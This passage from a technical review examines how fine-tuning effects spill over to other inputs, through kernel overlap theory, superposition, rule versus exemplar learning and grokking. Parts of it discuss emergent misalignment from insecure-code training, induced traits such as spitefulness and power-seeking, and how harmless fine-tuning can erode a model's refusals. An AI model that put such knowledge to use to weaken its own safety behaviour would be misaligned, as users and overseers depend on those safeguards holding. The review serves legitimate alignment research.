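Strength and breadth are therefore separable in the third sense at any overlap below 1, but separating them becomes harder as the overlap approaches 1. Gradient descent on *u* alone never finds the narrow solution because it never changes the second weight. To find that solution, the developer has to add *v* to the training data with a target of zero or penalize changes to the output for *v* in some other way.

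The narrow solution prevents spillover only to *v*, the input it protects. A third input, (0.6, −0.8), also overlaps *u* by 0.6. Ordinary training raises its output by 0.6, but the narrow solution raises it by 1.2, which is more than the change on *u* itself. An evaluator who tested only *v* would miss this spillover.

### A lower bound on spillover

*Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends this picture to nonlinear networks by replacing the input with the gradient ∇*f*(*x*). Two inputs overlap if changing the same parameters moves both outputs in the same direction.

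The gradients of the fine-tuning examples, and all combinations of them, form what Awasthi and colleagues call the fine-tuning tangent space. In lazy training, the parameters move almost entirely within it. The tangent-space overlap *γ* measures how much such movement must affect a chosen set of evaluation inputs:

*γ*² = smallest average of (∇*f*(*x*)·*q*)² over all directions *q* of length 1 in the tangent space

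The average is over the evaluation inputs *x*. If *u* is the only training example and *v* is the only evaluation input, the tangent space is a line and *γ* is 0.6.

Their main theorem then says that

average squared change on evaluation inputs ≥ *c*·*γ*²·*E*²/*σ*²

where *E*² is the sum of the squared changes on the training examples, *σ* is the most that one unit of parameter movement can change the training outputs, and *c* is a fixed positive constant. In the two-input model, *E* and *σ* are both 1 and the average squared change is exactly *γ*², or 0.36.

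Gradient descent keeps the parameters in the tangent space, and fitting the new labels requires them to move at least *E*/*σ*. Each unit of movement there changes the evaluation outputs by at least *γ* (root mean square), so in a linear model they change by at least *γE*/*σ*. Most of the proof deals with two errors that a linear model does not have, which arise because the gradients change during training and the outputs do not change linearly with the parameters. Both errors are small compared with this bound if the edit is small enough.

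The theorem assumes a squared-error loss, small steps, and training that fits the examples completely. It also assumes that gradients change smoothly with the parameters and that no training example's gradient is a linear combination of the others'. It does not require an infinitely wide network or any particular architecture.

Developers often try to limit side effects by keeping the parameters close to their pretrained values. The two-input model shows why this can fail. The change that also affects *v* has length 1, while the change that leaves *v* unaffected has length 1.25, so a penalty on length favours the first. A penalty strong enough to halve the change on *u* also halves the change on *v*, so relative breadth stays at 0.6. The penalty also keeps training close to lazy, as in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, so the bound applies.

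The bound weakens as the fine-tuning set grows, because *γ* depends on whichever direction affects the evaluation inputs least. If the developer adds a second training example that has nothing in common with *u* or *v*, the tangent space gains a direction with no effect on *v*, so *γ* drops to zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. Training on both examples still raises the output on *v* by 0.6, so a low *γ* is not evidence that a change won't affect other inputs.

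This limits how far the theorem applies to emergent misalignment. The insecure-code dataset contains thousands of programs, and language models train on the log-probability of text instead of squared error. Awasthi and colleagues offer their result as a plausible explanation and say that it needs a more detailed test in real language models.

### Overlap against distance

Awasthi and colleagues tested the theory on a linear model and two small networks, one of which had a single attention layer. They trained each model on 5,000 examples from two groups, A and B. They then altered the labels of a few examples from A, fine-tuned the model on those examples, and measured the mean squared change in its outputs for B. Each result is an average over 40 trials.

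In one experiment, the inputs in each group lay close to a six-dimensional subspace of an 80-dimensional space, and the researchers varied how many of the six directions the groups shared. With 32 fine-tuning examples, going from no shared directions to six increased spillover from 0.0026 to 0.1555 in the linear model and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the attention network. The calculated tangent-space overlap also rose. When the researchers penalized movement away from the pretrained weights, the attention network's parameters moved much less, but large overlap still produced large spillover.

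Another experiment tested whether distance between inputs could explain spillover instead. The researchers kept the averages of groups A and B the same but increased B's variance to as much as 80 times A's. Spillover increased as B's inputs got farther from the fine-tuning examples, whereas it should have decreased if behaviour spread mainly to nearby inputs.

That result is weaker than it looks, because the more distant inputs were also larger. In a linear model, doubling an input doubles any change in its output. Inputs with four times the variance are twice as large, so the squared change in their outputs should quadruple from their size alone.

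The subspace experiment gives better evidence against distance as the explanation for spillover. Both groups are centred on zero and the examples are independent, so the average squared distance between an A example and a B example is the same however many directions the groups share. Yet spillover in the linear model differed by a factor of 60. Average distance cannot explain that difference, although the closest pairs get closer when the groups share directions.

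### Superposition in language models

Features don't interfere with each other when their directions are all at right angles, but three neurons allow only three such directions. If three neurons represent six features, the features must overlap, and even in the best arrangement every pair has a cosine of about 0.45 or −0.45. Raising one feature's output by 1 then moves each of the other five up or down by about 0.45, even if their meanings are unrelated. Researchers call this crowding of features superposition.

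Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, looked for it in language models by studying methods that edit single facts. These methods treat a layer as a store in which each fact has a key, a pattern of activations, and the layer's weights turn the key into a value that later layers use. If an edit changes the value for key *k_e* by *δ*, the value for another key *k_j* changes by *p*·*δ*, where

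*p* = (*k_e*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k_j*) / (*k_e*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k_e*)

and *C* records how the stored keys vary together. Apart from the rescaling by *C*, this has the same form as the kernel ratio that gives relative breadth.

Hu and colleagues found overlapping keys in every layer of every model they examined, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. Most values of *p* were close to zero, but a minority were much larger. A single edit should therefore leave most facts almost unchanged and disturb a few considerably. These disturbances add up, and two leading editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, leave models unusable after dozens or hundreds of edits. Larger models stored facts at closer to right angles to one another, so they overlapped less.

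The formula describes a calculated edit to one layer, whereas fine-tuning usually changes many layers. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead measured overlap as the cosine between the gradients of two facts, and checked whether it predicted how an edit to one fact affected the other. For example, an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria should also change the model's answer about his language to Arabic. The correlation between the cosine and success on such related facts was as high as 0.85.

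The change also carried to statements where it was wrong. The edited models still answered "Syria" when asked to complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of", and the gradients for the original and negated facts were very similar. The models could also answer "Syria" when asked about his language. The gradient for that answer overlapped more with the edit's gradient than the gradient for the correct answer did. In a model that knew both Chinese and English, edits in one language carried poorly to the other, and the gradients for the two languages had almost no overlap. In these cases, how far a change spread depended more on shared parameters than on what logically followed from it.

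One of their results fits the geometry less well. On questions whose answers should have stayed the same, gradient overlap had no significant correlation with the change in the model's answers. These cases matter most for unwanted spillover. The editing methods are designed to preserve other stored facts, which may have weakened the link. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't protect those facts unless a developer adds a way to do so.

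### Shared parts and shared shifts

Freezing the shared parts of a network tests more directly whether they carry a change. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) first looked for the components that matter most for sentiment classification, question answering and translation in four models. For each internal connection, they estimated how much performance would suffer if it carried the signal from a corrupted input, then selected the components attached to the 400 most important connections.

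Fine-tuning on one task generally made the models worse at a different kind of task, and the damage tended to be greater when the two tasks shared more components. When Li and colleagues froze the shared components and fine-tuned the rest, the models recovered part of the lost performance. This suggests that changes to the shared components caused some of the damage, but freezing them may also have limited how well the models learned the new task. Ruling that out would require comparing models that had learned the new task equally well with and without freezing.

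The recovery was partial, so these components are not the only way one task affects another. The experiment gives limited support to separability in the fourth sense, because some parts matter for only one task but the shared parts matter for both.

More overlap went with more harm here, although people often expect shared machinery to help related tasks. Overlap determines how strongly a change carries over, and whether the change helps depends on what the second task needs. Awasthi and colleagues use a squared measure of spillover, which does not distinguish changes for the better from changes for the worse.

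In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested the role of overlap in emergent misalignment. They used LoRA to fine-tune two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on insecure code or risky financial advice, then compared the activations for each prompt before and after fine-tuning. The main directions in which activations shifted on the training prompts could largely reproduce the shifts on new prompts. With 128 directions, the average cosines were about 0.7 to 0.9.

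They then asked whether overlap before fine-tuning predicted which new prompts would shift in the same way as the training prompts. They measured overlap along 128 directions, with random directions as a control. The table shows how much of the variation a fitted curve explained.

| Activations compared | Directions from training prompts | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, last token of prompt | 83.9% | 3.4% |
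| Final layer, last token of prompt | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Middle layer, average over prompt | 24.6% | 9.0% |
| Final layer, average over prompt | 17.7% | 1.0% |

Overlap with the training prompts did better than random directions in all three combinations of model, training data and test questions, but it was a strong predictor in only one. The experiment tested predictions of how closely the shift in a prompt's activations resembles the shift for the training prompts, and a prompt with a similar shift does not necessarily get a harmful answer. In a separate analysis, however, Zhang and colleagues found that activations before fine-tuning explained 20–50% of the variation in how well aligned the answers were afterwards.

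### Is spillover symmetric?

The two-input model also implies that training on *v* should raise the output on *u* by 0.6, just as training on *u* raises the output on *v* by 0.6. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) offer a test of this in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They induced 24 traits, such as cooperation, spitefulness and power-seeking, one at a time in three language models and measured the effect of each on all the others. Their methods included prompting, fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait.

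Across all the methods, the average change in the other traits was typically about a quarter of the change in the target trait, and it tended to be larger when the target trait changed more (a rank correlation of 0.45). This is roughly what shared features would produce. But the effect of trait A on trait B poorly predicted the effect of B on A, with a rank correlation of 0.18 for fine-tuning and 0.56 for reinforcement learning. For example, training for spitefulness changed the models' style of reasoning far more than training for a style of reasoning changed their spitefulness.

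Some asymmetry is possible even with a fixed kernel. If *v* were twice as long, training on *u* would raise the output on *v* by 1.2 for each unit it raised the output on *u*, but training on *v* would raise the output on *u* by only 0.3 for each unit on *v*. Hunter and colleagues also found that models in many runs drifted in characteristic ways, whatever the target trait. This shared drift could move trait B during training on A without any special overlap between the two. They ran each combination only once, so chance may also account for part of the asymmetry.

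### When training bends towards a protected behaviour

Overlap predicts the effect of a small step, but a longer run can change behaviour that had no overlap with the training data at the start. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives an exact formula for one step of gradient descent on a text *D*. With a learning rate of *η*, the change in the log-probability of another text *Q* is

*η*·(*g_Q*·*g_D*) + a curvature term proportional to *η*²

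where *g_Q* and *g_D* are the gradients of the two texts' log-probabilities. If the gradients are at right angles, the first term is zero and the curvature term alone decides whether *Q* becomes more or less probable.

Curvature can also change the direction of training. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use this to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data, such as maths problems, can weaken a model's refusals. They argue that a small number of directions in parameter space are critical to safety. The gradient changes as the parameters move, and it may turn towards those directions. Without this turn, unrelated training should hardly affect them, because a random update in a space of *n* dimensions has only about *d*/*n* of its squared length in any given set of *d* directions.

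A network with two weights shows how fine-tuning on one skill can change another behaviour. Let *a* control a maths skill and *b* control refusals, with both starting at zero. Let the fine-tuning loss be −*a* − 0.1*ab* and the damage to refusals be *b*²/2. At the start, the gradient has no component along *b*. Once *a* is positive, increasing *b* also lowers the loss, so further training increases *b* and damages refusals.

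| Training time | Maths weight *a* | Refusal weight *b* | Damage to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 4.11 | 0.81 | 0.329 |

Doubling the training time doubles *a*, quadruples *b* and multiplies the damage by about 16. Springer and colleagues prove that damage grows at least this fast (as the fourth power of time) early in training if safety depends on a few sharply curved directions, the first update almost avoids them, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss pushes later updates into them.

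In this example, the ratio of *b* to *a* rises from 0.05 to 0.20, so spillover grows relative to strength as training continues. Removing the *b* component from the first update would have no effect, since it is already zero, but removing it from every update would keep *b* at zero while *a* continued to grow. Strength and spillover would then be separable in the third sense. In a real network the critical directions may rotate, so a developer would have to keep finding them again.

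This is consistent with the bound from Awasthi and colleagues, who treat the bending as a small error because they assume a small edit and an overlap above zero. Springer and colleagues start where the overlap is close to zero, so the bending is most of what remains.

Their experiments support only part of the theory. They fine-tuned two small language models on seven datasets and found that safety did depend mainly on a few directions. With full fine-tuning, the overlap between the final weight changes and these directions mostly separated the harmful datasets from the benign ones. One dataset of selected harmless instructions was an exception, and the measure did not clearly work with LoRA. They did not measure the curvature that is supposed to bend the path, because this required too much computation, so the fourth-power law remains untested.

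Springer and colleagues also describe the loss of safety as unavoidable, which is a stronger claim than their results support. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the original Llama model scored 1.11, and it scored 1.10 after LoRA training on either conversation summaries or maths problems. The theorem depends on the curvature condition, and these two runs suggest that the condition may not hold for every harmless dataset.

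## Stored cases or a general rule

A model may refuse requests for bomb recipes because they resemble requests in its training data, or because they meet a condition, such as being dangerous, that triggers refusal wherever it holds. How strength and breadth change together should depend on which explanation is correct.

If training stores individual cases, more training on one request strengthens the behaviour for that request and, to a lesser extent, for similar ones. The behaviour then broadens mainly when the developer adds cases. If training instead installs a general rule, a single quantity sets the behaviour's strength wherever the rule's condition holds, so the behaviour strengthens across all those requests together.

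Kernel values can represent either stored cases or a general rule. Suppose a model refuses when its output exceeds 1. In a lookup-like version, the kernel is 1 between each request and itself, 0.6 between requests about bombs and grenades, and 0.1 between either of these and a request about poison. In a rule-like version, the kernel is 1 between any two dangerous requests. The table gives the outputs after training.

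| Training | Grenade, lookup-like | Poison, lookup-like | Grenade, rule-like | Poison, rule-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb request, to an output of 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bomb request, to an output of 4 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 4 | 4 |
| Bomb and poison requests, both to 2 | 1.27 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the lookup-like model were trained on bombs alone, its bomb output would have to reach 10 before it refused the poison request. Adding a poison example makes it refuse that request while the bomb output stays at 2, so the choice of cases changes breadth at a fixed strength. In the rule-like model, no choice of dangerous examples can do this, and breadth would change only if the rule's condition changed. A rule can still be narrow, such as "Refuse requests about bombs".

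### Categories and past tenses

Psychologists argued about these two pictures long before anyone fine-tuned a language model. In exemplar models of categorization, people remember individual members of a category and compare new items with them. Robert Nosofsky's version, published in 1986, adds up the similarities:

probability of category A = (summed similarity to members of A) / (summed similarity to members of all categories)

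Similarity decreases with distance, and attention determines how much each feature contributes to the distance.

Suppose a learner sees a green diamond called a "dax", then a purple diamond and a purple circle both called "feps", and must name a green circle. Colour alone predicts all three labels, so someone who has inferred a colour rule says "dax". Suppose instead that an exemplar model gives colour and shape equal attention, and each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3. The green circle has a similarity of 0.3 to the dax, 0.09 to the purple diamond and 0.3 to the purple circle, so the probability of "dax" is 43%. If all the attention moves to colour, a mismatch in shape has no effect and a mismatch in colour multiplies similarity by 0.09. The probability of "dax" rises to 85%, although the model still stores the same three cases.

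Nosofsky tested his exemplar model by having people identify individual figures and also sort them into categories. People's confusions between figures predicted how they sorted the figures, once the model allowed attention to shift towards the relevant features. This result made exemplar models more credible but also harder to distinguish from rule-based models.

A similar dispute concerned the English past tense. In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland described a network that converted verb stems into past-tense forms without any explicit rule. They trained it on 10 common verbs, most of them irregular, then added 410 more, most of them regular. The network began to add "-ed" to irregular verbs it had previously got right, but later got them right again. Children make similar errors, so Rumelhart and McClelland treated this sequence as a test their network had passed. They also tested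 it on unfamiliar verbs.

Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the errors appeared because the training vocabulary had suddenly changed, which does not happen to children. The network also produced strange forms for some unfamiliar verbs, such as "membled" for "mailed". Pinker and Prince held that a rule adds "-ed" to any verb, while memory supplies the irregular forms. Sandeep Prasada and Pinker tested this view in 1993 using verbs that sounded unlike any the speakers knew. People's ratings of regular forms depended little on similarity to known regular verbs, while their ratings of irregular forms depended much more on similarity to known irregular verbs.

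### Every trained network as a sum over its examples

A theorem about gradient descent seems to settle the matter for neural networks in favour of stored cases. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, starts from the fact that each small training step changes a new output by a sum over the training examples. This holds even when the kernel changes during training, so the total change is a sum too, with a different kernel *K_t* at each step *t*:

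*f*(*x*′) = *f*₀(*x*′) − *η* Σ_t Σ_i *s_i*(*t*) *K_t*(*x*′, *x_i*)

Here *f*₀ is the model before training, and *η* and *s_i* are again the learning rate and the slope of the loss. Adding up the kernel values along the whole path of training gives the path kernel:

*K*_path(*x*′, *x_i*) = *η* Σ_t *K_t*(*x*′, *x_i*)

The output then becomes

*f*(*x*′) = *f*₀(*x*′) + Σ_i *a_i* *K*_path(*x*′, *x_i*)

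where *a_i* is the average of −*s_i*(*t*), weighted by *K_t*(*x*′, *x_i*). This has the form of a kernel machine, a method that stores training examples and compares each new input with them. Domingos concludes that a network's weights are effectively a superposition of its training examples, and doubts that deep learning discovers new representations.

The main objection is that *a_i* depends on the new input *x*′, whereas an ordinary kernel machine gives each stored example one weight and uses it for every input. Domingos acknowledges this difference. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Equivalence between Neural Network and Support Vector Machine* that it can make the result much more complex than a typical kernel machine. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022) say in *Can neural networks extrapolate?* that only the network's rate of change at each moment is exactly a kernel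 machine.

The theorem also assumes infinitely small steps. Courtois and colleagues derive a version for steps of finite size, with an error term that grows with the sum of the squared learning rates. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, find that ordinary step sizes introduce significant error. They remove this error by averaging the new input's gradient along each step, which expresses the network exactly as a sum of kernel machines, one per step.

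For classifiers, Bell and colleagues can combine these into a single kernel machine by treating the calculation of log-probabilities as part of the network, which keeps the slope of the loss constant. The combination also requires the network to start with the same output for every input. A pretrained model's outputs already differ between inputs, so a formula for fine-tuning has to keep those original outputs as a separate term.

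Even with these corrections, any network trained this way can be described, at least approximately, in terms of its training examples. But nobody can write down the path kernel until training has finished. For example, in the three-weight network with both layers trained, the relative breadth of 0.62 on input A is an average of the kernel ratio as it fell during training. The path kernel reproduces this result because it includes the change in the features.

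### A sum over cases can follow a rule

If every trained network has a lookup description, then finding one is not evidence that the network hasn't learned a general rule. In the rule-like model above, the kernel is 1 between any two dangerous requests, so the output on any such request is the sum of the coefficients, regardless of which dangerous requests the network trained on. A network that relies on stored cases has a kernel that fades with distance from each example, whereas a rule-like network has one that is flat wherever a condition holds and drops sharply where it stops holding.

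Domingos suggests that networks often fail far from their training data because they are approximately kernel machines. But he also observes that inputs far apart in ordinary terms can be close under the kernel, as all the peaks of a sine wave are. The theorem therefore does not determine how far a behaviour spreads.

Courtois and colleagues looked for cases where gradient descent finds a general algorithm. One task was to fill in a shape from its outline. A simple method is to scan each row and count outline pixels, because an odd count means the scan is inside the shape. An image network reached nearly 100% accuracy on shapes like those in training, but on a more complex shape its answer overlapped the correct one by only 51%.

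They then tried single rows of 128 zeros and ones, with a network designed to count the ones perfectly if given suitable weights. They trained it on 10,000 rows that each contained 10 ones. A width of 2 was enough in theory, but at widths below 8, training found the solution only if it started very close to it. At widths of 8 or more, training found the solution, and the error was about 0.0000001 on rows with 20 ones. Enlarging one component of the network prevented training from finding the solution at any width.

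When they added more layers instead, training produced an imperfect solution. The error was about 0.0001 on rows with 4 ones, 0.001 with 10 and 0.01 with 20. It was lower on the unfamiliar rows with 4 ones than on rows like those in training, so it seems to have grown more with the number of ones than with distance from the training data. The same kind of training on the same task produced an almost exact rule in one network and an approximate one in another.

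### Fitting labels that follow no rule

Networks can also learn labels that follow no rule. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of the CIFAR-10 photographs with random ones. The table compares three networks trained on the true labels and on the random ones, without the usual methods for discouraging memorization.

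| Network | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three-layer network | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |

CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so chance is 10%, and the networks had learned the random label of each image separately. A larger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Networks with perfect accuracy on their training images can therefore have very different accuracies on new ones, so strength does not determine breadth. However, the comparison also changes which cases are covered, because random labels cover only the individual training images.

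The experiment shows that networks can store cases, but not that they do so when they could learn a pattern instead. Limited storage would rarely make learning the pattern necessary. *When Thoughts Become Memory* gives an upper limit on what fine-tuning can store, equal to the number of trainable parameters times the number of bits in each. The same limit applies to a network trained from scratch. The 50,000 random labels contain about 166,000 bits, while the Inception network's 1.65 million parameters can hold at most about 53 million bits at 32 bits each.

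*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why neural networks' ability to generalize is a puzzle for classical learning theory. Networks can fit random labels, so they are not limited to representing simple patterns. Their success with real labels must therefore depend on something else, such as how training selects among the many solutions that fit.

A network can learn useful features even from memorizing random labels. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), training on random labels sometimes helped networks learn better when they were then fine-tuned on different images. In other conditions it made them learn worse, because their later layers had become too specialized.

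### Which features a network uses

The green circle can help distinguish the two accounts, because the rule and the exemplar model with equal attention classify it differently. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) used it to test networks in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*. They trained one set of networks on only the green and purple diamonds, and another set on the purple circle as well. A network that has learned the colour rule should do equally well on the green circle in both cases, because the purple circle fits the rule. In a network that compares whole examples, training on the purple circle should make the answer "fep" more likely.

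Further experiments used the same design with film reviews and photographs of celebrities. In one version, a network learned to recognize positive and negative reviews from examples without the word "film", then classified reviews of one sentiment that contained it. The extra training group consisted of reviews of the opposite sentiment that contained "film".

| Task | Tested on | Accuracy without the extra group | Accuracy with it |
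|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative review | Reviews with "film" | 84% | 30.1% |
| Male or not | Blond men | 75.1% | 60.2% |
| Blond or not | Blond men | 68.2% | 49.8% |

The extra data was consistent with the rule, but it made the correct response narrower. In a simpler task with two numeric features, a linear classifier lost no accuracy, a similarity-based method lost a lot, and neural networks fell in between. Wider networks lost more than narrower ones. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that standard networks tend to be exemplar-based, though they describe the contrast with rule-based learning as a continuum in how many features a learner uses.

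A simpler explanation is that the networks learned a shortcut. In the extra group, the word "film" always appeared with one sentiment, which created a correlation of 0.58 between the word and the label. Dasgupta and colleagues checked other training sets with the same correlation and found almost no loss. But this check does not rule out the shortcut, because in their design any other set with that correlation must include some examples of the combination used in the test.

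In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) applied the test to transformers, the type of network used in most language models, and got the opposite result. Each item consisted of two lists of 32 numbers, one list for each feature. When the transformers learned the labels through training, they followed the rule completely. When the labeled examples appeared only in the prompt, two examples shared a feature with the test item, and the transformers chose their labels equally often.

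The two studies differ in architecture and materials. A network detects the word "film" much more easily than sentiment, whereas Chan and colleagues' features were equally easy to learn. This difference cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because Dasgupta and colleagues also found a loss for pairs of facial features that were about equally easy. Testing both kinds of network on the same items would help separate the effects of architecture and materials. For now, the results count against any claim that learning through weights is always rule-like or always lookup-like.

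Earlier training also affects whether a model uses a rule or similarity to generalise from examples in its prompt. Chan and colleagues gave language models a version of the test that used words for colours and shapes. A model with 70 billion parameters was partly rule-based, while one with 1 billion relied almost entirely on similarity. Small transformers became rule-based with examples in the prompt after training on sequences that required a rule.

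### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

Fine-tuning often looks narrower when the test requires using a fact in a new way. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information through fine-tuning or in the prompt. One dataset had 3,600 descriptions of fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, and the model had to choose the name given the description.

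Accuracy was almost perfect with the dataset in the prompt but close to zero after fine-tuning, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The wrong options were names that had come after descriptions in training, and the fine-tuned model always preferred them. Its low score therefore reflects a strong learned preference for those names as well as a failure to reverse the facts.

The gap was smaller in a dataset about 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words in place of real ones. Fine-tuning on 2,200 short documents produced some correct reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model could infer the answers indirectly from other facts in the documents. The prompt still gave better results overall, but it helped very little with categories for which the documents stated only one fact.

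They also had a language model rephrase the training data and draw inferences from it, then added the results to the fine-tuning set. This improved fine-tuning on every dataset, and often made it better than using the prompt. Adding new cases increased breadth, as expected if the network stores cases. But the additions also stated many of the tested relations more explicitly, which would also help a network that learns rules.

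These results need not conflict with those of Chan and colleagues. A model can learn in its weights to respond consistently to a name with the right description, and still be unable to give the name from the description. Chan and colleagues also tested which features decide a label, while Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a fact is available in another form. According to *When Thoughts Become Memory*, a prompt also acts like a change to the weights that the model recomputes for each question, while fine-tuning makes one change for all questions. Lampinen and colleagues tested only one model, and a prompt may have less of an advantage in others.

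A model can also move between general and case-based strategies during training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studied transformers that predict the next symbol in sequences from a fixed set of random processes. With a memorizing strategy, the transformer identifies which training process produced the sequence. With a generalizing strategy, it counts symbols or pairs of symbols in the sequence, which also works on new processes. With an intermediate number of training processes, the transformers generalized for a while and then overfitted to the training set. Further training improved their performance on the training processes and reduced it on new ones. This is the reverse of grokking, in which a network moves from memorized answers to an algorithm.

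### Many partial rules

Training may also install many partial rules, each with its own range, instead of one general rule or a list of stored cases. Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes proposed a version of this view in the past-tense debate. They reported in 2003 that people's ratings of regular past tenses depend on how the verb sounds. English verbs that end in a voiceless fricative, such as the "f" sound in "laugh" or the "s" sound in "miss", are all regular, and people are especially confident about the regular past tense of new verbs of that kind. Albright and Hayes modelled this with many rules, each of which had a context and a measure of reliability.

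Some results from networks fit this view. After Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on syllogisms, it did better than chance on new inferences, possibly because a simple association is enough for some forms of argument. A model that has seen "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may produce "All X include Z" by association, but the same association gives wrong answers when "some" replaces "all". Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with only part of the labels randomized. The networks still fitted every training label, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. They had apparently learned the pattern in the remaining labels and stored the random ones as exceptions.

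Better evidence would come from measuring how hundreds of new prompts respond to the same training. The three views predict different patterns.

| Experiment | Stored cases | One rule | Many partial rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train longer on one case | Effect fades gradually with distance | All cases under the rule rise together | Groups of cases rise together, at different rates |
| Add one case of a new kind | Its neighbours rise | No change if the rule already covers it | A whole new group rises |
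| Disable one component | Scattered or gradual losses | Losses wherever the rule applies | One group loses the behaviour and others keep it |

Finding groups of prompts that produce the same behaviour would not be enough to show a general rule, because a network that relies on stored cases would also produce such groups if the prompts themselves fall into clusters. An experimenter would need some prompts that meet a proposed condition but look unlike the training cases, and others that look like the training cases but don't meet the condition. If the behaviour followed the condition in both sets, similarity to stored cases would explain it poorly, unless the measure of similarity already included the condition.

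Partial rules would also make strength and breadth easier to separate. Suppose a model has one rule for refusing requests about bombs and another for refusing all dangerous requests. As in the toy network with two weights, training could weaken the first rule and strengthen the second by the same amount, which would extend refusal to requests about poison without changing the response to requests about bombs. The third sense of separability would then hold, and so would the fourth if different components implemented the two rules. But a developer who tests only requests about bombs cannot tell which rule the model has learned, because the model would refuse them all under either rule.

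## Grokking, where generalization comes long after fit

A network can memorize its training examples and then, after much more training on them, switch to a rule that also works on new examples. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Accuracy on the training examples reaches its maximum early, when accuracy on new examples has hardly begun to rise.

### The original experiment

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. For example, 90 + 10 = 3 in addition modulo 97. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The networks had to infer such relations from the entries in the arithmetic table.

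In the best-known run, a network was trained on division modulo 97, using a random half of the table's 9,312 entries. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to become close to perfect. For much of the delay, the loss on the held-out entries was rising.

The length of the delay depends on the amount of training data. When networks trained on larger shares of the table, training and held-out accuracy rose more or less together. When the task was to combine rearrangements of five objects and networks trained on 25–30% of the table, each 1% of the data removed increased the number of steps needed to generalize by 40–50%. On some operations, the networks did not generalize within the allotted steps. On *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, they only memorized the training data, even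 when they trained on 95% of the table.

### An algorithm that forms before accuracy rises

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one such network had learned. They trained the network, a one-layer transformer, to add numbers modulo 113 using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Training included weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

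The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding angles. The number *a* gets the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the frequency *k* is how many times the numbers go around the circle. The network represents *a* and *b* by the sines and cosines of their angles, then combines them with identities such as

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)·cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)·sin(*wb*)

Finally, it gives each possible answer *c* a logit that depends on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is 1 when *c* is correct.

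A single frequency barely distinguishes some wrong answers from the right one. At *k* = 14, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The network mainly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 in total and the answer off by 8 only about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing frequencies from the logits. Removing any of the five greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. They then used the same removals to measure progress during training. Restricted loss is the loss with only the five frequencies kept, and excluded loss is the loss on the training examples with only those five removed, which measures how well the network does without the algorithm.

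| Passes over the data | Training loss | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Stays low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the first phase, the network memorizes the training examples. In the second, it increasingly uses the algorithm on them, although its training loss hardly changes. The sudden improvement in held-out performance comes only in the third phase, when weight decay removes most of what the network had memorized.

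### Is the jump in the network or in the score?

If the algorithm forms gradually, the sudden jump could come from how accuracy is scored. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that noise from the memorized solution interferes with the general algorithm until the algorithm is strong enough to compete.

Suppose the general algorithm adds *g* to the logit margin of the correct answer on every entry. The memorized solution adds *m* on trained entries but subtracts *m* on held-out ones because it favours a wrong answer there. Training then gradually replaces *m* with *g*.

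| *g* | *m* | Trained margin | Held-out margin | Held-out probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
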